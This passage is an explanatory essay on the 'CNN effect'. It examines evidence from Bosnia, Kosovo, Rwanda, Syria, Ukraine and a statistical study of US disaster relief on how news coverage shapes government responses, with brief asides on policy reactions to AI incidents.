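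Robinson's test ended with the threat of 23 July, so the Bosnian result concerns a threat, which is a smaller commitment than bombing. NATO began Operation Deliberate Force, its sustained bombing of Bosnian Serb forces, on 30 August, after a shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. Robinson later cited that campaign as an example of air power triggered by the media, but his counts for July do not establish that the media triggered it.

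In responding to an AI incident, a government would weigh money, industrial interests and rivalry with other countries more than soldiers' lives. It risks very little by holding a hearing but could lose a lot by passing a law that restricts its leading technology companies. If Robinson's finding also applies to AI, publicity after an incident should lead to hearings and voluntary commitments much more readily than to binding rules.

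### How much the two cases can prove

In *The Policy-Media Interaction Model*, Robinson (2000) called his study of Bosnia and Kosovo a "plausibility probe", meaning a first check on whether the model was worth testing on more cases. His conclusions are therefore preliminary.

The most serious problem is that the two cases differed in the size of the military commitment as well as in the government's certainty. An undecided government was under pressure to threaten air strikes in Bosnia, while a decided one was under pressure to start a ground war in Kosovo. Clinton may have been so firm in 1999 because a ground war was such a large commitment, in which case certainty was partly a result of the commitment's size and not a separate influence. To separate the two effects, we would need a case in which coverage pressed an undecided government to make a large commitment, or a decided government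 to make a small one. Somalia doesn't help, because there was so little coverage before Bush decided to send troops.

Robinson also had no case of an undecided government facing mild coverage, so he could not show that critical framing is necessary. An undecided government might have protected Gorazde without it.

It is also hard to measure a government's uncertainty independently of the outcome. In hindsight, governments that change course usually look undecided and those that hold out look decided. If researchers judge certainty this way, no outcome can disprove the model. Robinson tried to avoid the problem by looking at what officials were debating before the decision, but this still requires a good deal of judgement, since most governments contain someone who disagrees.

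Kosovo shows how hard it can be to classify a government as decided. Clinton reportedly decided in late May or early June 1999 to launch a ground offensive after all, though the war ended before any invasion. If the reports were true, his policy was less certain than it looked. Robinson replied that the coverage was most critical in April, when the policy held, and had softened by the time Clinton supposedly changed his mind. This is a good argument against crediting the newspapers with the change, but it doesn't show that the government was decided, because Clinton may have been certain only while he believed the bombing would work.

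The same problem arises when someone explains a government's response to an AI incident by saying that the government was "ready to act". This explanation is informative only if researchers can establish how firm the government's position was before the incident.

In 2005, Eytan Gilboa, a scholar of international communication, reviewed a decade of research on the CNN effect. He concluded that researchers had not yet presented enough evidence to validate it and that many had exaggerated it. He also thought the debate had drawn attention away from other ways global television affects international relations.

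Gilboa's verdict seems fair for the strong claim that news coverage forces governments to intervene. Bosnia is Robinson's only positive case, and it has a credible rival explanation. The weaker claim, that coverage sometimes helps persuade an undecided government to respond in a way that requires little of it, has more support, though it is also harder to disprove. Robinson has moved towards this weaker claim. In his 2013 essay he wrote that armed intervention was the response the media were *least* likely to influence. In *The CNN Effect and Humanitarian Crisis* (2017), he again wrote that any influence depends on policy uncertainty and on the risks and costs of intervening.

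### The massacres before the Kosovo war

Robinson studied Kosovo after the bombing had begun, when NATO had already made its main decision. Bahador (2005), in *The impact of globalization on war*, studied the fifteen months before the bombing and argued that pictures of massacres had helped move Western governments towards war.

Bahador's counts cover the main evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. Malinowski (2009) reproduced them in *Wpływ efektu CNN na odbiór wydarzeń w Kosowie*, a Polish study of the same events. The table gives total minutes for the two calendar weeks in which each story broke and developed.

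| Massacre | Minutes of news in two weeks | Stories that took the Albanian side | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drenica, February and March 1998 | 75 | 9 of 22 | Secretary of State Madeleine Albright sought a tougher policy but found little support |
| Gornje Obrinje, 26 September 1998 | 147 | 17 of 22 | On 13 October NATO ordered its aircraft to prepare for strikes |
| Racak, 15 January 1999 | 92 | Not given | Albright's colleagues accepted her plan to threaten force; bombing began on 24 March |

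The coverage became more one-sided as the policy became tougher, which fits Bahador's argument. But NATO had formally warned of possible air strikes on 24 September, two days before the killings at Gornje Obrinje, so the threat was already developing when the pictures appeared. Massacres account for only three of the six main peaks in coverage that Malinowski identified. In the other three, the news was following what governments did: a NATO air exercise, the peace talks at Rambouillet in France, and the diplomacy of the last week before the bombing.

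The Racak killings are the best evidence for an effect. On 15 January, before news of them reached Washington, Clinton's senior advisers declined to adopt Albright's proposal for an ultimatum backed by air power. Journalists and international observers then found 45 bodies, and the American head of the observers, William Walker, showed his shock on camera. Serbian authorities said the dead were guerrillas killed in fighting. The advisers adopted the proposal on 19 January, only four days after declining it, so Racak probably changed the decision. However, Walker's mission would have reported the killings to Washington even if no journalist had been there, so we can't be sure how much the coverage added.

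In *Did the Global War on Terror end the CNN effect?* (2011), Bahador used this history to answer the common objection that, in each supposed case of the CNN effect in the 1990s, someone in government already wanted to intervene. Bahador accepted this but thought unexpected pictures worked by strengthening such officials, so that some of their colleagues changed their minds or became less able to resist. Albright had been arguing for force since Drenica, and Racak helped her win the argument. If nobody in power supported a policy, Bahador expected pictures in its favour to have no effect, or not to be broadcast at all.

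Robinson, citing Bahador's book, accepted the Kosovo air war as a second case in which the media triggered the use of air power. Kosovo therefore fits his model both as a case of an undecided government and as a case of a decided one. Before 24 March 1999, officials disagreed about bombing, and the coverage may have helped those who wanted it. Afterwards, Clinton had a policy, and newspaper criticism didn't change it.

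The two men disagreed about how often such openings occur. Robinson thought media influence on major decisions had become much less likely since the attacks of 11 September 2001, because audiences were more fragmented and governments put more effort into managing the news. Bahador thought that disagreement among officials was normal, even during the Cuban missile crisis, and that much depended on a leader's choice of advisers. If a president picks advisers for their independent judgement, they will argue with one another, and a shocking event can sway the outcome. Bahador suspected that George W. Bush's preference for loyalty explained the lack of open dissent in his administration better than the war on terror did.

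## Rwanda, Syria and Ukraine: heavy suffering, limited responses

In the best-known cases of the CNN effect, a government acted, which is why people suspected that television had influenced it. Many other disasters have led to little or no action. News organisations ignored some of them. In others, governments saw the pictures but stayed out or did too little to make much difference.

### Crises without cameras

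In 1993, fighting between Hutus and Tutsis killed about 50,000 people in Burundi. According to Livingston, the American broadcast networks ignored it. The BBC's George Alagiah filmed the slaughter that October, but Gowing (1997) found in *Media Coverage* that nobody else followed up his reports and that they had no effect on other countries.

Bosnia received about half the mentions in Livingston's count of thirteen emergencies in 1995 and 1996. American troops had landed in Haiti in 1994, and the New York Times mentioned that country 654 times. It mentioned Ethiopia 15 times, although about three times as many people were at risk there.

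Officials notice when the cameras are elsewhere. Gowing (1994), in *Real Time Television Coverage of Armed Conflicts and Diplomatic Crises*, quotes a senior Downing Street official who said the government was "under no pressure" over crises that were not on television. Private donors behave similarly. Franks (2015), in *From Pictures to Policy*, compared three appeals by a group of British charities:

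| Disaster | Television coverage | Raised by the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone and floods in Orissa, India, 1999 | Very little, because the authorities restricted access | £7 million |
| Floods in Mozambique, 2000 | Dramatic helicopter rescues from treetops | More than £30 million |
| Earthquake in Gujarat, India, 2001 | Heavy | £24 million |

The Orissa disaster affected 10 to 15 million people, so its scale doesn't explain the low total. Donors gave generously to Gujarat, so reluctance to give to India doesn't explain it either, although Britain has closer ties with Gujarat than with Orissa.

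But governments sometimes act without publicity. Franks notes that Angola and Sudan received a reasonable amount of official aid during years when the media hardly mentioned them. The Clinton administration showed more interest in Burundi before the television coverage than during it. In the spring of 1996, when the press was barely covering the country, the administration proposed a UN force to prevent a genocide there. That July, a massacre of more than 300 people and a military coup brought in reporters with satellite dishes, and UN officials used the coverage to try to shame the United States into helping. The State Department replied that America could not lead everywhere. Within a week, a bomb at the Atlanta Olympics had pushed Burundi out of the news.

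### Rwanda: coverage without a rescue

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began to murder the Tutsi minority, along with Hutus who favoured sharing power. By July they had killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people. The UN Security Council cut its peacekeeping force from 2,500 soldiers to 270, and the United States did not intervene.

Only two international journalists were in Rwanda when the killing began in April 1994. Even so, Lyn Graybill's *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* found that American networks covered the slaughter more heavily that April and May than they had covered Somalia in 1992, excluding the troop landings of December 1992. Viewers saw thousands of bodies that had floated down a river into Lake Victoria. Graybill had begun her research believing that America had done nothing because television had not shown the killing.

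Much of this coverage misdescribed what was happening. Early reports were mainly about the evacuation of Americans and Europeans. Journalists then presented the genocide as a civil war or an outbreak of ancient tribal hatred, which was also how the Rwandan government wanted outsiders to see it. Viewers could easily conclude that there was nobody to rescue and that outsiders could do nothing to help.

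In January a CIA analyst had warned that half a million people could die if fighting resumed. James Woods, a senior Pentagon official for Africa, later said that the government knew by the second week that the killing was planned. State Department spokesmen nevertheless avoided calling the killing genocide. Hardly anyone in Congress pressed for action as Senator Kassebaum had over Somalia. Senator Dole said he saw no national interest in Rwanda. Two other senators wrote to Clinton in May asking him to support sending UN troops, and he took 27 days to answer.

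Better coverage of Rwanda might have helped. In a 1994 poll, 65 percent of Americans said the United States should intervene to stop genocide always or in most cases, so the public might have been receptive to accurate reporting. An international evaluation of the response also concluded that distorted reporting had contributed to the failure to act. But Graybill doubted that even accurate and moving broadcasts would have persuaded Clinton to intervene so soon after Mogadishu, and she noted that Americans did not feel strongly enough to protest. PDD-25, the restrictive policy that followed Somalia, gave officials another reason to refuse.

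Her conclusion is convincing about American ground troops but less so about smaller steps. Governments would not even provide aircraft to carry the 5,500 peacekeepers whom other countries eventually pledged to the UN. If reports of a planned extermination had come earlier and a few determined senators had taken them up, that might have been enough to get those aircraft.

American help came in July, after the killing had largely ended. Hutus, many of them killers, had fled to camps around Goma in Zaire, where thousands died of cholera. The networks ran 15 percent more broadcasts on the refugees than they had on the genocide, and CNN devoted nearly 70 percent of its Rwanda coverage to the refugees. On 22 July Clinton announced that the American military would fly in supplies. A senior official called the mission "almost a made-to-order operation" for what the United States could do quickly,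 in a place that was not very dangerous.

Robinson and Livingston thought that coverage had probably influenced this mission. Graybill suspected the reverse, that reporters were following an administration that had finally found something it could do. The timing does not show which view is right, because the coverage and the operation grew together. Either way, the relief flight coincided with pictures of the refugees, after earlier pictures of the murders had not produced a rescue. According to Gowing, the relief also helped create vast permanent camps that sheltered perpetrators of the genocide and contributed to the crisis in eastern Zaire in 1996.

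### Why officials choose gestures

Gowing called the Goma operation a "calculated palliative". He had developed his view of cosmetic responses in 1994, after more than a hundred interviews with politicians, officials and military officers. One senior British official called such responses "pseudo decisions for pseudo action".

His best-documented example is Irma Hadzimuratovic, a five-year-old girl in Sarajevo. On 30 July 1993 a mortar bomb left shrapnel in her spine. Reuters covered the attack in three lines. Eight days later her doctor walked into the BBC's office and persuaded a correspondent to film her. Parliaments were on holiday that August, and editors were short of news. Within about two days Britain's prime minister, John Major, had organised a military airlift for Irma and 40 others.

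UN staff were furious that Britain had bypassed their list of 400 deserving cases. "Sarajevo is not a supermarket," said Sylvana Foa of the UN refugee agency. Cynics turned Irma's name into an acronym for "Instant Response to Media Attention". The airlift still probably saved several lives, though it did not change the siege of Sarajevo. In *Instant pictures, instant policy*, Gowing (1994) credits the publicity with offers of 1,800 hospital beds worldwide.

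The interviews suggest several reasons for choosing measures of this kind:

- **Officials want to look active while they decide.** A Downing Street adviser said they had to seem concerned "without giving away positions" before they had considered what to do.
- **They expect the story to pass.** In private meetings, foreign ministers asked aloud whether they had to respond or could wait for the pictures to fade.
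- **They distrust early reports.** After the shelling of a Sarajevo market in February 1994, nearly everyone blamed the Serbs, but UN investigators later declined to say who had fired.
- **Allies can agree on them.** A small, safe operation was often the only thing that a group of governments would all accept.

Some officials also believed that nothing larger would work. Britain's foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, defended the airlift by saying that it was right to help some people even if it was impossible to help everybody. That is a fair defence of flying out wounded children, though it also suited a government that had decided against fighting in Bosnia.

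Gowing's evidence is weak because most of his witnesses were anonymous and politicians like to say that they stood firm. Officials told a writer for the American Journalism Review much the same, but their accounts have the same weakness. Government files are better evidence, and Franks used them to study the Ethiopian famine of 1984. British diplomats had been reporting the famine for months when the BBC broadcast pictures on 23 October. The next day the foreign secretary announced £5 million in aid, and Downing Street soon insisted on sending food in Royal Air Force planes, regardless of whether relief workers in Ethiopia wanted the planes.

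Virtually none of the money was new, according to the files. The prime minister's office told the defence and aid ministries to settle the cost of the flights between them, and a minister had to apologise to MPs after the government announced the same funds twice. Ethiopia was a Soviet ally, which made ministers reluctant to do more. People who had treated the famine as a strong example of the CNN effect had judged the response by how it looked. Observers could easily make the same mistake after an AI incident, when a government may announce a task force or testing programme that it had already planned and funded.

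### Two gas attacks in Syria

Two American presidents responded differently to similar pictures from Syria. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in a suburb of Damascus, and activists' videos of choking children spread around the world. President Obama had earlier called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and at first he favoured air strikes. On 31 August he announced that he would seek approval from Congress, which he knew he might not get. He then accepted a Russian-brokered deal for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons.

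In April 2017 another gas attack hit the village of Khan Sheikhoun. President Trump, who as a private citizen had urged Obama not to attack Syria, said the attack on children had a "big impact" on him. About 63 hours after the first images appeared, he ordered dozens of cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airfield.

Doucet (2018), in *Syria & the CNN Effect*, reports that one scholar confidently attributed Trump's decision to strike Syria to the CNN effect. The pictures do seem to have affected him, and aides said he kept bringing them up. But he also wanted to look stronger than Obama, and several of his advisers already thought Obama had weakened America by not striking in 2013. His officers also offered him a strike that was large enough to send a signal but too small to risk a wider war.

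Trump said his attitude to Syria had changed, but his policy soon reverted. He quietly cancelled the CIA's programme to arm Syrian rebels, and there were repeated reports of further, smaller chemical attacks. The missile strike was far more dangerous than an airlift of children, but it served a similar purpose. Obama's refusal to strike arguably achieved more, because the deal removed Syria's declared chemical weapons, though some weapons remained.

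Obama was not immune to pressure either, although he avoided television news and prided himself on resisting emotional decisions. His advisers told Doucet that years of terrible images, which Congress and foreign allies amplified, pushed him into arming rebels he doubted could win. One official said the training programme let the government "point to something". By that account, pressure from coverage helped to produce a covert programme that reportedly cost $1 billion a year and failed. The advisers had reason to blame outside pressure for a failed policy, but their account suggests that such pressure can lead a government to spend heavily on a gesture.

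The public also limited what either man could do. In 2013 clear majorities of Americans opposed missile strikes. Coverage probably did little to change their minds, since the largest part of the cable networks' Syria reporting was about whether America should get involved. Al Jazeera America ran the most humanitarian stories, but even there they made up only 6 percent of coverage.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

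On 2 September 2015 a Turkish photographer photographed the body of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy, lying face down on a beach. He had drowned as his family tried to reach Greece. The Syrian war had by then killed hundreds of thousands of people, and few of those deaths had received as much attention.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues measured the response to the photograph by tracking donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. In the week after the photograph appeared, the fund received more than a hundred times as many donations a day as in the week before. Most of the increase had gone within about six weeks. The researchers had no comparison group, and huge numbers of refugees were crossing Europe at the time, which would have raised donations anyway. But the jump was so sudden that the photograph very probably caused much of it.

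Some governments also acted. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, had just said that taking in more and more refugees was not the answer, but on 7 September he promised to resettle 20,000 Syrians by 2020. Such a quick reversal suggests that the picture and the public reaction mattered. The promise was limited. It amounted to about 4,000 people a year, and Britain took them directly from the region, so it did nothing for people already crossing the sea. Britain did reach the total, in early 2021.

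The photograph gets too much credit for policy changes in other countries. Germany had already decided in August to stop sending most Syrians back to the first European country they had entered. Canada's Liberal Party had promised to take 25,000 Syrians months before the boy died. His death did make refugees a major issue in that autumn's election in Canada, where his aunt lived.

The welcome did not last. Germany brought back border controls on 13 September, eleven days after the photograph. Sweden announced much stricter asylum rules in November. In March 2016 the European Union agreed with Turkey to send back people who crossed to the Greek islands. By then, governments were responding to the arrival of more than a million people and, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, to fears of terrorism.

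### Relief at the expense of prevention

In 2000 the Danish political scientist Peter Viggo Jakobsen argued that news coverage affects how aid money is spent more than it affects whether governments intervene. He said that news organisations mostly ignore conflicts before the violence starts and after it ends. Governments and charities follow the coverage, so they shift money from prevention and rebuilding to emergency relief in the few wars that reporters are showing. Long-term measures usually save more lives for the money, so coverage can make the overall response worse even when it increases generosity.

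Gowing's interviews include a small example from late 1992, when the BBC filmed patients living in misery at a mental hospital in the Bosnian town of Tarcin. The UN's relief officer had known about the hospital for some time, but the BBC's visit led him to send help at once. British troops left their planned work to deliver it, which delayed other UN relief operations by 48 hours. During the Mozambique floods, Britain sent helicopters at huge expense, but they arrived too late to be of much use. Paying for nearby South African helicopters would have made more sense.

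These cases show that coverage drew effort towards whatever was visible. They do not show that anyone cut a prevention budget to pay for it. Showing that would require spending figures covering many years, and some of the relief money might never have gone to prevention anyway. The first part of Jakobsen's argument is still well supported. Gowing likewise found that reporters usually arrive after the fighting has begun, too late to help prevent it. Hamilton (2019), in *Atrocity Prevention in the New Media Landscape*, thought this had become worse because at least twenty American news organisations closed their foreign bureaus between 1998 and 2011. A correspondent who has lived in a country for years can notice signs of coming violence that a visitor would miss.

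A government agency responsible for AI safety could face the same problem if each public failure drew its staff away from testing the next generation of systems.

### Ukraine and fading attention

Most of the crises above held the world's attention for days or weeks, but the war in Ukraine has been on screens since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. UN monitors have since recorded more than 56,000 civilian casualties, including over 15,000 deaths, and called 2025 the deadliest year for civilians since 2022. *The Russia-Ukraine War Reveals the Limits of "CNN Effect"*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that constant exposure has made such suffering seem normal and produced "outrage fatigue".

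The article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of public attention. Its assessment of the coverage also depends partly on whether the coverage restrained the war. That is a hard test, because Russia's government controls most of what its citizens see, and the CNN effect was a claim about governments that have to answer to their viewers.

Hamilton gave a reason to expect attention to last longer now. Editors want novelty, but people living through a war still post videos in its eighth year, and policy makers still see them. Doucet, however, reports that American coverage of Syria rose sharply only when the story had a strong domestic angle, such as Trump's air strikes or his ban on travellers from several Muslim-majority countries. News organisations can evidently lose interest even when images keep arriving.

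Coverage of the war in Ukraine plausibly helped to sustain support that governments already wanted to give. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, reporting kept the war prominent and supported humanitarian work and international involvement, but media attention alone probably does not explain the scale of the aid. The record of aid suggests that politics mattered more. In April 2024 the US Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine after months of delay. In 2025 the new Trump administration stopped almost all new donations, while European governments increased theirs. Americans and Europeans were seeing much the same pictures, but European governments thought their own security depended on the outcome.

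## Five thousand natural disasters: measuring the effect of a news story

The effect of news coverage in each case so far is open to argument, because the suffering that drew the cameras also gave governments a reason to act. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Eisensee and Strömberg separated these influences by studying thousands of smaller decisions. They asked whether the United States was less likely to help victims of foreign disasters when an unrelated event, such as the Olympic Games, was filling the news.

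"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" opens with two storms in India. One reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000 in May 1999. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine High School massacre. The American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, a similar storm had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. The networks covered that one because there was less competing news. Two days later the American ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared a disaster, which made US government relief available. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received no such relief.

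Celeste may have had other reasons for treating the storms differently, so the economists collected data on 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. More than half were floods or storms. They left out wars, so their results do not cover crises like Bosnia or Rwanda. The evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned 10 to 12 percent of the disasters. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, which had pushed for a larger American role in Somalia, helped the victims of 19 percent.

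### Why the Olympics are useful

A disaster that made the news was 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than one that did not, after the economists allowed for the country, the type of disaster, the year and the month. But worse disasters attract both reporters and aid. When the economists also allowed for the numbers of people killed and affected, the gap shrank to between 13 and 16 points. Those counts don't fully measure how bad a disaster is, since they leave out things like how desperate the survivors are. Officials who have already decided to send help may also alert the press.

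Ideally, researchers would toss a coin to decide which disasters appear on television. Severity would then be about the same in both groups, and any difference in relief would be due to the coverage. Nobody can run that experiment, but chance events sometimes approximate it. An **instrumental variable** is a factor that changes the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. The Olympics can serve as one because they take airtime away from floods and earthquakes without making them any more or less severe.

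Eisensee and Strömberg used two instruments. The first was the number of days just after a disaster that fell during any of 18 Olympic Games. The second was "news pressure", the minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. News pressure averaged just under eight minutes. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three segments took up 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

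In simplified form, the model has two equations:

relief = α × news + controls + ε

news = β₁ × news pressure + β₂ × Olympics + controls + ω

*Relief* is 1 if the victims received American relief and 0 if not, and *news* is 1 if the networks covered the disaster and 0 if not. The economists wanted to estimate α, the amount by which coverage raises the chance of relief. The controls include the country and the season. The error terms, ε for relief and ω for news, contain everything the economists could not measure. Both include severity they could not measure, so a simple comparison of covered and ignored disasters is misleading.

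The second equation predicts each disaster's chance of coverage from the competing news and the controls. This predicted chance then replaces actual coverage in the first equation. Two equally serious disasters can have different predicted chances because one happened during the Olympics, and the method estimates α only from such differences.

### From three and four to 0.7

When the top three segments ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. That means that out of every 100 disasters, about four lost coverage and three lost relief. If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, losing coverage lowered those four disasters' chance of relief by about 75 percentage points (3 ÷ 4), or 73 with unrounded figures.

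The Olympics lowered the chance of coverage by about 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 6. Dividing 6 by 5 implies that coverage raised the chance of relief by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Using the two instruments together and allowing for the numbers killed and affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a news story raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points.

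### Average and borderline disasters

An effect of 68 points seems to contradict the comparison that gave at most 16. The two figures describe different groups of disasters.

In a hypothetical set of 100 disasters, officials would help with 10 whether or not the networks covered them, help with 15 only if the networks covered them, and ignore the other 75 either way. Putting a randomly chosen disaster on the news would then raise its chance of relief by 15 percentage points.

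Competing news, such as the Olympics, changes the coverage only of borderline disasters. Editors would report a catastrophic earthquake even during the Games, and they would ignore a small landslide on the quietest day of the year. Officials are probably undecided about many of the same borderline disasters, because deaths and other signs of severity influence both editors and officials. If officials would act only with news coverage in seven out of ten of these cases, coverage would increase the share they acted on by 70 percentage points.

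The data support this explanation. Among disasters whose characteristics gave them about an even chance of making the news, those that were covered were 23 percentage points more likely to receive relief. Where coverage was almost certain or very unlikely, it made practically no difference. The average effect is therefore probably no more than about 16 points, and may be less, since severity that the data don't measure tends to inflate that figure.

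The borderline group is also fairly small, since even the change from the quietest period in the data to the busiest would move only about 16 disasters in 100 on or off the news. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that the same change lowered the chance of relief by about 8 percentage points. Deaths affect these decisions so little that a disaster in the busiest period had to kill nearly six times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one in the quietest. During the Olympics it had to kill about three times as many.

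### How firm the estimate is

The standard error of the 68-point estimate is about 25 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 points to the maximum of 100. The study gives good evidence that coverage helped borderline disasters get relief, but only a rough idea of how much. The table shows how the estimate changed when the economists varied the method.

| Version | Effect of coverage on relief, in percentage points | Standard error |
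|---|---|---|
| Both instruments, without deaths or numbers affected | 82.4 | 25.3 |
| Adding deaths and numbers affected | 67.7 | 25.5 |
| Only the 2,926 disasters with full casualty figures | 63.4 | 33.4 |
| Ignoring days with disaster stories when measuring news pressure | 83.5 | 26.0 |
| Only sudden or clearly dated disasters | 75.6 | 25.8 |
| Leaving out the busiest third of each year | 85.1 | 46.0 |
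| News pressure as the only instrument | 74 | Not given |
| The Olympics as the only instrument | 110 | Not given |

The Olympics-only result is probably due largely to chance, since only 448 of the disasters happened close enough to the Games to count. A statistical test found no significant disagreement between the two instruments, but the estimates are so imprecise that the test could easily miss a real one. The instruments are also only moderately strong. They scored about 11 on a standard test of whether an instrument changes the supposed cause enough to be useful, and statisticians often want a score of at least 10.

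A more serious worry is that big news might distract officials as well as editors. An ambassador absorbed in the September 11 attacks might neglect a flood whether or not it was on television. The economists checked for this by dropping the busiest third of each year, reasoning that officials were unlikely to declare a disaster just because little else was happening. The estimate held up, but its standard error nearly doubled, which makes the check less reassuring. They also removed the four most politically charged Summer Olympics (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and the link between the Games and relief stayed about the same. Baseball's World Series seemed to crowd out disasters in a similar way, but the effect was too weak to rule out chance.

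Distraction among officials seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because those who made the declarations were mostly stationed in the countries where the disasters happened, and dealing with emergencies there was part of their job. But the estimate may include the influence of newspapers, which also have less room for floods when there is bigger news.

### What the officials decided

The decisions in this study were much smaller than those in Bosnia or Somalia. The American ambassador or head of mission normally declares the disaster. Until 2002 a declaration released up to $25,000, and after that, according to Eisensee and Strömberg, up to $50,000. USAID's *ADS Chapter 251* (2020), the American aid agency's own rulebook, still put the first sum at $25,000. The rules require three things:

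- The disaster is too large for the affected community to cope with.
- Representatives of the people affected want help.
- Responding is in the interest of the United States.

Each of these conditions leaves room for judgement, so publicity can influence the decision without anyone breaking the rules. Congress had already created and funded the programme, and the ambassador faced no organised opposition. A declaration could lead to much more aid, because some American food aid depended on it. In 2002 other US agencies spent an average of four dollars for every dollar the disaster office spent. However, Eisensee and Strömberg measured only whether relief was given, so their figure of 68 points does not cover the amount.

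A declaration uses existing legal powers and is especially cheap, so the finding fits Robinson's view that the media can most easily influence cheap, safe responses. The finding is a poor guide to whether a news story could produce a new law, about AI or anything else.

Eisensee and Strömberg also could not tell how the coverage affected policy. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, or officials may have wanted favourable publicity. An ambassador may have treated a news story as a sign that Americans cared about the disaster, even if no one had complained. In that case coverage could change policy without first changing public opinion, much as Dauber suspected after Mogadishu.

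### Sudden disasters and slow ones

If coverage affects relief, editors' preferences influence who gets help. The networks covered about a third of earthquakes but hardly any famines or epidemics. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated how many people each kind of disaster would have to kill to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person in the same country.

| Disaster | Share in the news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
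|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

People often quote this result as one volcano death for every 40,000 drought deaths, because the paper's introduction puts it that way. The detailed results give 40,000 for food shortages and about 2,400 for droughts.

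The ratios are huge because the chance of coverage rises so slowly with the number of deaths. A volcano is about 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than a food shortage that kills the same number of people. Ten times as many deaths raises the chance of coverage by only about 14 points, so the food shortage's death toll would have to increase tenfold more than four times over to make coverage equally likely. For the same reason, a small error in the estimates changes the ratio a lot. The data include only 38 food shortages, and changing their estimate by one standard error would make the ratio about five times larger or smaller. The networks clearly preferred sudden disasters, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

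Andrew Natsios, who had coordinated American aid to Somalia, observed that wars and famines offer fewer spectacular events to report than earthquakes and volcanoes do, which helps explain the preference. Coverage also favored some regions over others. An African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as a European one of the same type to have an equal chance of being covered.

The last column of the table shows that officials did not base relief only on news coverage. They gave relief in 30 percent of droughts, a higher share than for volcanoes, although the networks covered only 4 percent of droughts. Droughts killed and affected far more people on average, and officials evidently learned about many droughts in other ways. Coverage helped earthquake and volcano victims in borderline cases, but most relief did not depend on it.

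Eisensee and Strömberg also found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Over short periods, this is the opposite of "disaster fatigue", the idea that one disaster makes the media less interested in the next. It does not rule out fatigue with a single war that lasts for years, as people have suggested about Ukraine.

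### Acting while attention is elsewhere

If publicity puts pressure on governments, they have a reason to do unpopular things when the public is paying attention to something else. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a British political adviser, told her superiors that it was "a very good day" to release any news they wanted to bury. Zhuravskaya (2017) quoted the memo as a notorious example in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. One memo doesn't show how common the practice is, but researchers have since looked for it by checking whether several kinds of decision coincide with competing news.

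Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, compared the dates of Israeli and Palestinian attacks between 2000 and 2011 with American news. They used predictable events, such as US elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup. Israeli forces carried out a deadly attack on 38.7 percent of ordinary days and on 53.2 percent of days when one of these events was due to dominate the American news.

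Several comparisons suggest that the timing was deliberate:

- Israeli attacks did not increase around natural disasters in the United States, which fill the news just as well but which nobody can plan for.
- The timing of targeted killings, which are hard to postpone, did not follow the American news.
- The pattern appeared in attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, and not in those with light weapons.
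- Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern.

Israel timed its attacks for the day before a busy news day. Television often reported an attack on the day it happened, but next-day reports were more likely to include funerals and interviews with victims' relatives. In 2002 General Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become chief of staff, said publicly that the army took news coverage into account and scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them harder to photograph.

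Durante and Zhuravskaya did not have enough data to tell whether expected coverage prevented any attacks or only moved them to another day. They did calculate that Israeli planners would give up a borderline attack if they expected its coverage to be in the top fifth by length. Either way, the pattern is strong evidence that a government changed its behaviour because of coverage it expected.

Most research on the CNN effect concerns presidents and ministers, but the same method also works for legislatures. In *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018) studied 200 US natural disasters and House votes on 1,525 bills. For roughly three days after a disaster, the evening news cut its political coverage by about 0.6 minutes from its usual level of about nine minutes. On the day of the disaster and the day after, the link between how members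 voted and how much money interest groups had given them became more than twice as strong.

Members from states that the disaster had not hit behaved the same way, so damage at home doesn't explain the result. The researchers also found no sign that the House was adding disaster aid to bills or rushing more bills to a vote. They could not show that donors were buying votes, because members may privately have agreed with their donors and felt freer to vote that way when fewer people were watching. The effect is somewhat surprising given how little coverage dropped, but the researchers thought that newspapers probably also covered politics less and people probably talked about it less.

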